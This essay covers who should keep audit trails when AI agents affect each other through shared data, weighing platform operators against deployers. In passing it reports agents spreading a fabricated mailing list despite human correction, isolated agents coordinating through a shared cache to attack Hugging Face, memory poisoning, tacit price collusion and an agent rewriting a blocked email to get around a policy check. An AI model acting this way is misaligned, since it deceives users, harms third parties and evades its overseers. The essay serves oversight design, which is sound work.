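# Platform and exchange operators as record-keepers for AI agents that interact indirectly

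## How agents affect each other through shared systems, and what a record of it would contain

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task for someone by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them. A link can be a request to a programming interface, a message in ordinary language, or a file system that both agents read from and write to. Agents that share a file system can affect each other without ever making contact, as when one changes a file and the other later opens it and acts on what it finds there.

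Agents that interact only through shared data leave no messages for an investigator to inspect. If something goes wrong, the evidence is a record of which agents changed the data, which ones read it afterwards, and in what order. Someone has to have kept that record, and people disagree about who should.

*Shared state* is data that several parties can read or change, such as a stock exchange's order book, a product listing, a database table or a web page. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists tickets, code repositories, spreadsheets, calendars and dashboards among the places where an agent's output ends up. These objects can outlive the run that produced them, and later agents or people may treat them as settled evidence. A *read* obtains a value from shared state, and a *write* creates, changes or deletes one.

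The *operator* is whoever runs the system that holds the shared state, such as an exchange, a marketplace, a platform or a database host. The *deployer* is the person or firm that runs an agent and for whom it acts. On Amazon's marketplace, Amazon is the operator, and a bookseller whose software adjusts prices there is a deployer. The web is an *open medium*, a system with no overall operator because many parties each run a part of it.

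### Direct requests and indirect interactions

A *call chain* is the sequence of direct requests from one program or agent to the next. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent sends a request to a web service, which launches background jobs, calls outside interfaces, writes files and alters database records. Ordinary tracing tools can follow all of these steps if each program passes on an identifier attached to the first request. But the trace ends at the database record. If another agent reads that record the next morning, its read starts a new chain with a new identifier, and nothing in either trace connects the two.

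In an *indirect interaction*, one agent changes data that another agent reads, which may change what the second agent does, with no message between them. Harm can spread this way. The survey describes research on a system called MAPLE-Guard, in which a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory moves into a shared memory and reaches agents that were not exposed to the original attack. Reid and colleagues sketch a marketplace where each seller's agent works out separately that rivals match every price cut, and all of them settle on high prices, so an inspector who read the sellers' communications with one another would find no evidence of coordination.

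Real cases tend to combine direct messages with influence through shared systems. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then searched for the contents for four days, although several humans told them that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues stress the role of the file, through which the false belief spread from agent to agent without a message. But o3's direct request came first, and AI Digest also blames the agents' stored memories, into which they had copied the claim.

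Some designers build in indirect interaction on purpose. In a blackboard system, specialist programs work on a common problem by posting to and reading from one shared store instead of messaging one another. The early AI system HEARSAY-II worked this way, and *AISAC* (2025), a scientific assistant made of several agents, uses the same approach with a database that its agents can read, write, append to and search. Agents can also interact by accident. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that hardly any organisation deliberately connects its agents across business functions, but that assistants working for different employees may encounter each other in documents, calendars and codebases.

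In a far larger accident in July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be kept apart found traces of each other in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This is a borderline case of indirect interaction because the agents came to write for one another, although they did so only by reading from and writing to the cache and never called each other.

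### The book about flies

A case from 2011 shows the mechanism with few complications. Amazon let outside sellers set prices with algorithms that took into account competitors' prices for the same title (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011). *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two such programs priced *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. A member of Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy and found 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy was listed at $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

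Eisen worked out the pricing rules by repeatedly reloading the page and comparing the prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Neither program had an upper limit. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, which would require a price well above everyone else's.

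If seller B's price is p at the start of a round, seller A sets its price to 0.9983p, and seller B then sets its own to 1.270589 times seller A's price, or about 1.2684p. After n rounds, seller B's price is about p × 1.2684ⁿ, so it doubles roughly every three rounds.

Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give about $3,536,675, the price Eisen saw at the end of the following day. Ten rounds give about $23,698,700. The actual peak, on April 18, was $23,698,655.93, so the two multipliers account for it to within fifty dollars. Under the same rules, an ordinary price of $135 would pass that peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

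The spiral requires both rules. If seller B's price had stayed fixed, seller A's would have settled just below it. Prices grew because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1; with a product below 1, the same loop would have driven both prices towards zero. On April 19, seller A's price fell to $106.23 and seller B's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed, but the price then started rising again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that it had reached $237.19 by April 23.

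Eisen could manage without a log because these programs, far simpler than language-model agents, followed fixed rules. The page was public, and the multipliers stayed the same to several digits day after day. An agent that reasons afresh about each price would not leave such a regular pattern.

### Three logs of the same round

The logs below are invented. They start from a price of $100 to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Seller A's program runs an extra time at noon on Monday, when nothing has changed, and posts the same price again.

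Seller A's own log:

| Time (seller A's clock) | Rival's price | Own price set to |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | $100.00 | $99.83 |
| Mon 12:00 | $100.00 | $99.83 |
| Tue 09:00 | $126.84 | $126.62 |

Seller B's own log:

| Time (seller B's clock) | Rival's price | Own price set to |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 16:10 | $99.83 | $126.84 |

The marketplace's log, in which each offer has its own version number that goes up by one at every write:

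| Row | Time | Account | Item | Operation | Version | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00:04 | A | B's offer | read | 7 | $100.00 |
| 2 | Mon 09:00:06 | A | A's offer | write | 12 | $99.83 |
| 3 | Mon 12:00:04 | A | B's offer | read | 7 | $100.00 |
| 4 | Mon 12:00:06 | A | A's offer | write | 13 | $99.83 |
| 5 | Mon 16:10:31 | B | A's offer | read | 13 | $99.83 |
| 6 | Mon 16:10:33 | B | B's offer | write | 8 | $126.84 |
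| 7 | Tue 09:00:04 | A | B's offer | read | 8 | $126.84 |
| 8 | Tue 09:00:06 | A | A's offer | write | 14 | $126.62 |

Seller A's log records what its program retrieved and how it responded. It has no entry for seller B's visit at 16:10, so seller A sees only that its rival's price jumped overnight. Seller B's log records the visit and the response, but not when the $99.83 price appeared or that seller A had derived it from seller B's own $100 price.

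*AgentSpy* (2026), a tool for observing single agents, logs and timestamps the calls an agent makes to open files, contact hosts and start programs. Even with this much detail, a list of the files an agent opened does not show who last changed them.

A careful reader with both sellers' logs could guess the sequence from the matching prices, except at noon. Seller A posted $99.83 twice, and the price alone doesn't show which of the two writes seller B's program read. That could matter if an employee had typed in the noon price by hand. The sellers' clocks may also differ. Reid and colleagues call the general problem a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the records across organisations.

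In the marketplace's log, reads can be joined to writes by matching version numbers. Seller B read version 13 of seller A's offer in row 5, and the write in row 4 created that version. Seller A read version 8 of seller B's offer in row 7, and the write in row 6 created that version. The log does not include the programs' internal workings, such as the multipliers 0.9983 and 1.270589. It would not include an agent's reasoning either, which only the deployer is likely to have.

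The example also assumes that every read is made from the seller's account. If the seller bought price data from a monitoring company, or used a program that viewed the page without logging in, the reads would appear under another account or under none. For the join, the account column needs only a *pseudonymous identifier*, a code that marks records as belonging to the same party without naming that party. A time-ordered record like this, kept so that others can later reconstruct what happened, is called an *audit trail*. The US stock and options markets have one that spans all exchanges, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

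### The reads-from link

Rows 4 and 5 are connected by a *reads-from link*, which joins a read to a write if the read returned the version of an item that the write created. Exactly one write creates each version, so a read of one item links to at most one write, but any number of reads can link to the same write. Rows 1 and 3 both link to the write that created version 7 of seller B's offer, which occurred before the extract begins. No read in the log links to row 2, because seller A replaced version 12 before seller B looked.

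Links of this kind fit into an older and more general account of influence between computers. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, pictures a system as a set of processes that exchange messages, each process being a sequence of events. An event a "happened before" an event b under any of these conditions:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in it;
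- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message;
- a happened before some other event, which happened before b.

In Lamport's terms, one event "happened before" another only if it could have affected the other. An earlier clock time is not enough. If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent.

The booksellers sent each other no messages, but Lamport notes that even a single computer counts as a distributed system if its memory units are treated as separate processes. Each offer on the marketplace can be treated as such a memory unit, so that a write sends a message to the offer and a read receives one from it. Seller A's noon write (row 4) happened before seller B's read (row 5), which happened before seller B's write (row 6), which happened before seller A's read on Tuesday (row 7). By the condition on intermediate events, seller A's Monday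 price could therefore affect its own Tuesday price through seller B, and the price climbed to $23 million as this loop repeated.

Suppose seller B changes the price of a different book at 11:00 on Monday, and seller A's program never looks at that book. The change comes an hour before seller A's noon write, but no path leads from one to the other, so the two events are concurrent.

The relation covers only what happens inside the system. In an example of Lamport's, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The system may place the friend's request first, because the phone call happened outside it. If the two booksellers had fixed their prices by telephone, the marketplace's log would contain no link for the call, so a missing link does not rule out influence.

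### A read is not yet a use

A reads-from link shows possible influence, but not that the reader used what it read. The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University includes a clear example. They gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and a small data store, which they described to each agent as its own scratch space. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of one calculation. One could work out the number 34 and the other 39, and the correct answer for both was the product, 1326.

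In a run that the researchers print step by step, each of these two agents saved its own number under the label used in its task, checked the store again, read the other's number and submitted 1326. The other two agents could each solve their problem alone. Both happened to save their answers under the label "eighth_term", so 77 replaced 52. The agent that had saved 52 then read 77. The researchers count this as a cross-agent read, meaning a read of an entry last written by a different agent, and it also meets the definition of a reads-from link. But the agent described 77 as incorrect in its output and submitted 52.

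On its own, the link behind this read looks the same as the links behind the reads that supplied the missing halves. The rest of the log shows that the agent that read 77 had earlier written to that label itself, whereas the paired agents read labels they had never written. The researchers use this difference for a stricter count that leaves out reads of labels the reader had already written. It filters out accidental rereading, but it does not establish that the reader used the value, since an agent can also ignore a value under a label it never wrote. A link by itself also does not show that the reader was looking for another agent's data. In a different set of runs, with the small model gpt-5-nano, 61 of 76 cross-agent reads came from agents that reread a label they had used themselves and got back a value that another agent had since put there.

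The researchers had to intervene to find out whether sharing made a difference. When they gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, the number of runs in which both agents in a pair reached the right answer fell from 49 of 50 to none for the model gpt-6-astra. In a second version that a colleague had built independently, it fell from 47 of 50 to none.

A marketplace cannot rerun Monday with the product page hidden from seller B to test whether B used the price it read there. In the case of the fly book, there is still strong evidence that it did, because B's new price was the same multiple of seller A's price in round after round. A single pair of rows would be much weaker evidence. Whether even a complete log can prove who caused a harm is a harder question.

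### Who could keep the record

There are four options for who would keep the record. Operators could record the reads and writes that pass through the systems they run. Deployers could each log what their own agents read and write, and join the logs when something needs explaining. A public authority could collect the records of many systems in one place. Or nobody could keep a comprehensive record, and investigators would work from whatever logs firms already keep for their own purposes.

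## The case for giving the duty to operators

Everything an agent does on a shared system passes through the operator's machines, which is why the marketplace in the bookseller example could link reads to writes when the sellers could not. The argument for making operators keep the record generalizes from that example. It has five premises, each with limits.

### What the operator can see

The operator sees every party's actions on its system, whereas a deployer sees only its own agent's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent A that passes infectious code or prompts to an agent B. Agent A's deployer would not see the effect on agent B.

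But an operator sees only what happens on its own system. If a seller's program reads a price on one marketplace and then changes a price on another, each operator sees only half of the interaction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that perhaps nobody has access to the overall state of a large multi-agent system, because its agents belong to many users and organisations. An operator also has to decide to keep what it sees. For example, a database needs a log of writes to recover from a crash, but it can run without recording who read what.

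The operator can put events in a single order. Two sellers' clocks may disagree by several minutes, enough to make a read appear to come before the write it depended on. The clocks on a large operator's machines can disagree too, but version numbers establish the order of writes to each item without relying on clocks. Deployers could not assign those numbers because none of them sees all the writes to an item.

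Operator records also cover agents whose deployers are unknown or refuse to help. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that people can download an AI system and run agents on their own hardware, outside any AI company's monitoring, and that a malicious user might do this to avoid detection. To change a price on a marketplace, such an agent still has to send the marketplace a request, which the operator can record.

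In most disputes between deployers, the operator is not under investigation, whereas a seller whose program caused a loss has a reason to edit or discard its own log. A deployer can reduce this suspicion by signing log entries as it makes them. But an operator can also have an interest in the dispute. Amazon, for example, competes with outside sellers on its own marketplace, and an operator's rules or software may have contributed to the harm.

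Finally, there are far fewer operators than agents, so fewer parties have to keep usable logs. Suppose each deployer has a 90% chance of producing a usable log, independently of the others. Investigators could then reconstruct an interaction between two deployers' agents 81% of the time, a chain through five deployers 59% of the time and a chain through twenty only 12% of the time. If one equally reliable operator kept the log instead, the figure would stay at 90% however many deployers took part. This advantage disappears if the chain crosses as many operators as deployers. And if the only operator's log fails, investigators have no log at all, whereas some of the deployers' logs would probably survive.

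All five premises best fit what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. No organisation can control the others' agents, but a marketplace or stock exchange can include logging in the terms that everyone accepts on joining.

### Who can keep the record most cheaply

Two theories from law and economics help explain why the law might place a duty on a party that did nothing wrong. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident for the least money.

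Suppose sparks from a train would start a fire that does $100 of damage to a farmer's field. The railway could prevent the fire for $60, and the farmer could prevent it for $10. If the farmer has to bear the loss, the farmer will spend the $10. If the railway has to bear it, the railway would do best to pay the farmer to prevent the fire. But the two would first have to agree on a price, and when many strangers are involved, bargaining can cost more than it saves.

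Logging should make it possible to explain a harm after it happens. A marketplace already receives every request, so it only has to add a few fields and keep the records. If the duty fell on the sellers, thousands of them would each have to build a log, agree on a format, synchronise their clocks and store data in case somebody asked for it. On this reasoning, the operator can keep the record at the lowest cost, unless storing every read turns out to be very expensive.

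The party that can keep the record at the lowest cost may not be the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Either bookseller could have prevented the $23 million price by giving its program an upper limit, while Amazon would have had to decide what price is absurd for each of millions of titles. Calabresi's test therefore supports having the marketplace keep the log and a court use it to place the loss on the seller who could have prevented it. The log would not stop a price spiral by itself, but it would help if sellers set limits because they expected someone to consult it.

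Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is about people whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraudulent sale of shares, because the company cannot go ahead without the approval. *Gatekeeper liability* penalises such people if they fail to refuse. Kraakman argued that it makes sense only under these conditions:

- penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough of them;
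- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in;
- the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers would rather take their business elsewhere;
- legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Penalties deter deployers least when they are hard to find, and operator records would add most in those same cases. People disagree about whether operators have enough reason of their own to keep good logs. The argument for a duty is stronger for marketplaces and exchanges than for file storage, because operators' records are less reliable when agents can easily go elsewhere. A bookseller who wants Amazon's customers has to go through Amazon, but an agent that only needs somewhere to leave a file can use another host. A logging duty would also cost operators less to meet than the duties of Kraakman's gatekeepers, because a marketplace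 would only have to record who set a price, not judge whether it is suspicious.

Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", gatekeepers who turn people away, from "chaperones", who watch over a continuing relationship. An operator that logs every read and write is close to a chaperone, and one that also checks who is behind an account before opening it is a bouncer as well.

### The environment as a designed component

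Researchers on multi-agent systems reached a similar division of labour for engineering reasons, long before agents ran on language models. Weyns, Schumacher and colleagues (2005) argued that functions that do not conceptually belong to agents should not be built into them. In *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2006) complained that designers tended to treat the environment, meaning everything in the system except the agents, in an ad hoc way, and wanted them to give it explicit responsibilities.

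"Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems" describes three levels of support that an environment can offer agents. At the basic level, agents deal with resources directly, as when an agent inserts two values into a database table. The abstraction level hides the technical details from agents. At the interaction-mediation level, the environment regulates access to shared resources and mediates between agents. A log of reads and writes requires this kind of mediation, or at least a point that every request has to pass through.

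This literature only partly supports an audit trail, because its designers mainly wanted agents to coordinate, which they can do without a history. Weyns and colleagues note that programs using a blackboard communicate anonymously. They also discuss digital pheromones, marks that agents leave in a shared space to guide one another, as ants do with scent. New deposits add to old ones, and the environment spreads the marks and lets them evaporate, so outdated information disappears. An agent that reads a mark gets a blend of many agents' deposits. To show who influenced whom, the operator would have to keep a record of each deposit after the marks had faded.

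Electronic institutions come closer to a record-keeping operator. They are software counterparts of human institutions such as auction houses, with rules about what agents may do. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented a program that runs them. Because they expected agents from different developers, some self-interested or even fraudulent, they did not let the agents interact directly. In their example, a market where buyers and sellers both submit prices, messages go through the program, which filters out any that break the rules or do not fit the current stage of trading. To do this, it tracks which agents are present, the content of their exchanges so far and the obligations each has yet to meet. In *Institutional Reality and Norms*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira also have the institution monitor whether agents comply with its norms.

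A program like AMELI already handles most of the information that an audit trail needs. But it uses that information to enforce rules during trading, and an investigator a year later would also need the earlier states that had since been replaced. AMELI's agents also communicate through formal statements with a sender and a receiver, so there are few silent reads to record.

### What recent authors ask of service providers

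Recent proposals for language-model agents differ on how much to record and who should record it. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend activity logs from companies that run agents for users and from companies that provide the tools and services agents use, such as a flight-booking site. The company running an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, while a service provider sees only what reaches its own service, though its log may better show the agent's effects there. They also recommend monitoring agents together, because price collusion involves several agents and may not be visible in the conduct of any one. Correlated price movements could be a warning sign.

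Chan and colleagues also describe service providers as "distributed enforcement mechanisms", an idea close to Kraakman's. A bank, for instance, could refuse access to agents that carry no identifier from a company it trusts. But an agent can get around this by using the website as a person would, instead of the interface meant for software. Chan and colleagues recommend more research before adoption, partly because of the risks to privacy and the danger of concentrating power.

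*Infrastructure for AI Agents* covers nine types of infrastructure, but not a shared activity log. The closest is the *agent channel*, a separate route for agents' traffic into a service such as Airbnb. It would let the operator monitor agents separately from human customers and shut them out if a malicious program were spreading among them. Chan and colleagues also propose a system that would let people and other agents report misbehaving agents they encounter. Such reports could provide information when agents run on private hardware and no intermediary monitors them.

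Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask for much more complete records. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for tamper-proof ledgers of all agent actions and standard audit trails that human or AI investigators could use to find the root cause of a failure. The group thinks this would make the question of legal liability tractable without settling it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds logging into the rules of a market for agents. Transactions and decisions would go into an append-only ledger, whose existing entries cannot be changed. Standardised logs would cover prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment as well as outputs, so that analysts could reconstruct chains of causes.

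In one of their examples, an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicate text, which makes every other agent's searches less accurate and more expensive. The market could charge for each write according to how much it repeats existing entries, with a high fee for text that is 95% redundant. Someone would have to compare each write with those entries as it arrived and charge it to an account, and the database's operator is the obvious candidate.

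Tomašev and colleagues are clearer about what the ledger should contain than about who should run it. They accept that their scheme needs some central infrastructure, and warn that whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or even use them as a weapon.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents' work. The two booksellers had no such layer. The marketplace was the only system they shared, so a similar principle for indirect interaction would give the task to the marketplace's operator.

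### Evidence from the state an agent leaves behind

These proposals assume that evidence from the shared system adds something to the agent's own record. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested a narrower version of that assumption in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They used a language model to judge whether an agent had done harm. One judge read the agent's record, which consisted of its instructions, tool calls and final message. Another, without seeing that record, used read-only tools to inspect the state the agent left behind, such as files or browser data. Both used the same model and the same definitions of harm.

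The researchers give the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a mailing group, as requested. The agent's record looks routine, and only the group's membership list shows that an outsider received the deck.

Across three sets of tasks, both judges gave a verdict on 127 real harms:

| Tasks | Real harms | Caught by both | State only | Agent's record only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
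| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| General computer use (OS-Harm) | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The judge that inspected the state caught 99 harms (78%), and the judge that read the agent's record caught 76 (60%). Together they caught 109 (86%). Much of the difference came from the browser tasks. On OS-Harm, the judge that read the agent's record caught slightly more harms (41 against 39), but the labels may have favoured that judge because people had assigned them by reading agents' records.

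Inspecting the state also produced more false alarms. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm cases, the state judge flagged 14 as harmful and the judge given the agent's record flagged 6. At least one of the two judges flagged 15 of the cases.

The experiment did not test an operator's log. Each run had a single agent, so there was no influence between agents, and the state judge saw the final state without a history of reads and writes. In one case that both judges missed, the agent had deleted documents, and the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. An operator's log would record the deletion. But it would help little in most of the ten cases where only the agent's record revealed the harm, because in eight of them the harm was that the agent complied with an instruction, and it did not change the environment.

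A smaller test bears on whether investigators can rely on records from the party under investigation. Setia and colleagues kept the agent's commands and their results identical, but added a preamble to the task stating that the action was authorised. The judge that read the agent's record caught 4 of 6 harms without the preamble and 1 of 6 with it, while the state judge caught all 6 both times. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

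On OS-Harm, two judges that each examined one kind of evidence together caught 77% of the harms, while a single judge with access to both kinds caught 69%. The single judge also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per case compared with 24.1 for the state judge. An investigator who has both a deployer's log and an operator's log may therefore do better to examine each separately before comparing them.

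### Accounts and the people behind them

A serious objection to relying on operators is that they see accounts but not the people behind them. If sellers A and B were one person with two accounts, the marketplace's log would show two parties reacting to each other's prices.

A platform can have far more agents than owners. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that it had found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database listed over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Anyone who treated each account as an independent party would have greatly overcounted the parties involved. Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had recorded them, which shows that an operator can keep this information. However, registration doesn't verify who an owner is, and one person could register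 several times.

Holding someone responsible requires knowing their name, not just their account code. Financial regulators already deal with a version of this problem. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects personal information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

The usual reply to the objection is that operators can establish identity at registration. Chan and colleagues use the term *identity binding* for authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity could stay private, as with a car's licence plate. Other parties would see a code while a registry held the name, and a trusted intermediary could release the name when there was a legal reason. The researchers expect digital platforms to be crucial to adoption,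 because customers may prefer services with an accountable person behind them and because platforms want to keep out fraud. In one case they mention, a man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent, including those created by other agents, must have an unforgeable identifier as a condition of entry. The identifier would be held in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. Under this rule, a Moltbook owner's 88 agents would all be linked to that owner.

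Operators cannot always identify an agent through registration. An agent might use forged or stolen identity documents. A verified account may run several agents at once, in which case the operator knows whom to ask but not which agent acted. Readers of a page that is open to everyone have no account to check. A marketplace could easily require a login to change a price, but requiring one to look at a price would turn away ordinary shoppers, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

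*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an agent without registering everyone in advance. An authority places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will encounter it, and the companies that supply agents search their own data for it. Simple verbal canaries worked almost perfectly on agents that were not trying to hide. For agents that were trying to hide, the researchers used canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing and are hard to filter out without making the agent worse at its task. The method would suit an operator that does not know who is behind a suspicious account, provided that the agent is still active and reading new content.

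## The case for deployers keeping their own records and joining them later

The case for relying on deployers starts with what operators' logs leave out. An operator's log shows what an account did on one system, but rarely what the deployer asked the agent to do, which options the agent rejected or what it was doing on other systems at the time.

### What only the deployer can record

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware through an online marketplace. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through somebody realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-control system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. In the marketplace's log this would look like any other purchase. Only the company's own records would show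 the two limits, when the change was made, and that the agent never checked again.

The deployer can also record failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks the message. The agent then rewrites the text and gets a person's approval for the new version. The email provider would see only the final message. Without a record of the earlier steps, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the policy or worked around it.

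Deployers also hold most of the evidence of motive. If several sellers' agents settle on high prices, the marketplace operator can see the prices, but the agents' written reasoning may show that each expected its rivals to match any cut. A model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it follows, but Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. In the experiment by Setia and colleagues, a few harms showed up only in the agent's own record.

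A deployer can log its agent's actions across different systems. Suppose an agent plans a trip by checking two airlines, a hotel site and a calendar, and then pays through a bank. Its deployer can record all of this in one log, in order and timestamped by one clock. The operators would have five separate logs, possibly under five different account names.

Finally, the deployer is the party that answers for the agent. It chose the instructions and permissions, and it can switch the agent off. Reid and colleagues want every agent's identifier to lead to a named owner, and they list three ways in which organisations lose that connection:

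- the agent acts through an account that several people share;
- one agent serves several users, and the log does not record whose task it was doing;
- the organisation's identity system does not link agents to owners at all.

An operator sees only an account in each of these cases and cannot repair the gap from outside.

Logging at the agent's end need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program from the same research group that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

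### How the separate logs would fit together

To repair the broken attribution chain between organisations, Reid and colleagues propose what they call a federated audit infrastructure, which combines log segments from each organisation, a shared identity system and a shared log that participants can check for tampering. They describe the components rather than a full procedure. For a buyer's agent, B-17, that orders equipment from a supplier's agent, S-3, it could work like this:

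1. The organisations agree on an identity system in which any of them can look up who is responsible for B-17. Each running copy of an agent has its own identifier, since several identical copies may be at work at once.
2. Each organisation logs its own agents. The buyer records that B-17 sent an order to S-3, and the supplier records that S-3 received an order from B-17.
3. Each organisation signs its segment. A signature here is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.
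4. The organisations enter the signed segments in the shared log.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators verify the signatures and join the segments at the point where both name B-17, S-3 and the same order.

A *hash chain* is a common way to expose tampering. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. If the other participants have kept a copy of the latest fingerprint, they will notice. Organisations that do not want to share their records with one another could enter only the records' fingerprints in the shared log and hand over the records themselves when there is an inquiry.

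Someone still has to run the identity system and the shared log. Reid and colleagues place both in the common framework that the organisations sign up to, which may belong to a marketplace. Their design therefore keeps a central component, although that component can hold far less than a full history of reads and writes.

### What a signature proves

Suppose seller B signs an entry stating that its program read a price of $99.83 at 16:10. The signature proves that somebody with seller B's key committed to that statement and that nobody has altered the text since. If seller B later claims that its program read $120, the new claim will conflict with its signed entry.

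But seller B could have signed a false entry. As Reid and colleagues put it, a signed record shows that the participant committed to its accuracy, not that the action happened. The signature also does not prove that seller B's clock was right or that the program did not make another read at 15:00 and leave it out.

Nian and colleagues rate how well a log is protected from tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed, and at level 1, nobody can delete or reorder them. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can verify without trusting the system that produced the log. The scale covers changes made after an entry is written, so a log can reach level 3 even if every entry was false from the start.

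When one agent sends another a message, both deployers observe the same event. The buyer signs a record that its agent B-17 sent the order, the supplier signs a record that its agent S-3 received it, and a false entry by either one will conflict with the other's. When an agent reads shared state, no second deployer observes the read. If seller B looks at seller A's price on a marketplace, seller A doesn't know about it and has no record to compare with seller B's entry, so only the marketplace can provide a second record.

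### Measures that follow the chain of delegation

*Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions for a sound audit, each with its own measures:

| Condition | The auditor's question | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear |
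| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record is sufficient to decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | The scale from 0 to 3 |

If a rule depends on a field that a log omits everywhere, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent followed the rule, no matter who keeps the log or how many events it contains. Suppose a marketplace bans sellers from basing prices on data that a rival has marked as a test. If no log records which version of a price a seller's program read, nobody can use the logs to determine whether the seller complied.

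The measure of responsibility follows the chain of delegation, from the program that carried out an action back to the person or firm that started the task. Its formula is:

attribution completeness = relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered ÷ all relevant actions

In the bookseller logs, seller A changed its price three times and seller B once. If every change can be traced through its seller's log to the seller's program and its owner, all four chains are complete and the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, the highest possible. But the two logs are not enough to determine which of seller A's prices seller B's program read.

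When an outcome comes from several components acting on one another, Nian and colleagues would replace the chain with a network, in which a link from one component to another means that the first one's output influenced what the second did. This describes the booksellers well, but they only sketch the idea and give no formula for scoring such a network or method for finding its links. Even direct chains are only partly solved, because Aegis records the program that made a call and its session but not everyone who delegated the task. The researchers list as an open problem how parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

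### Where law and guidance place the duty

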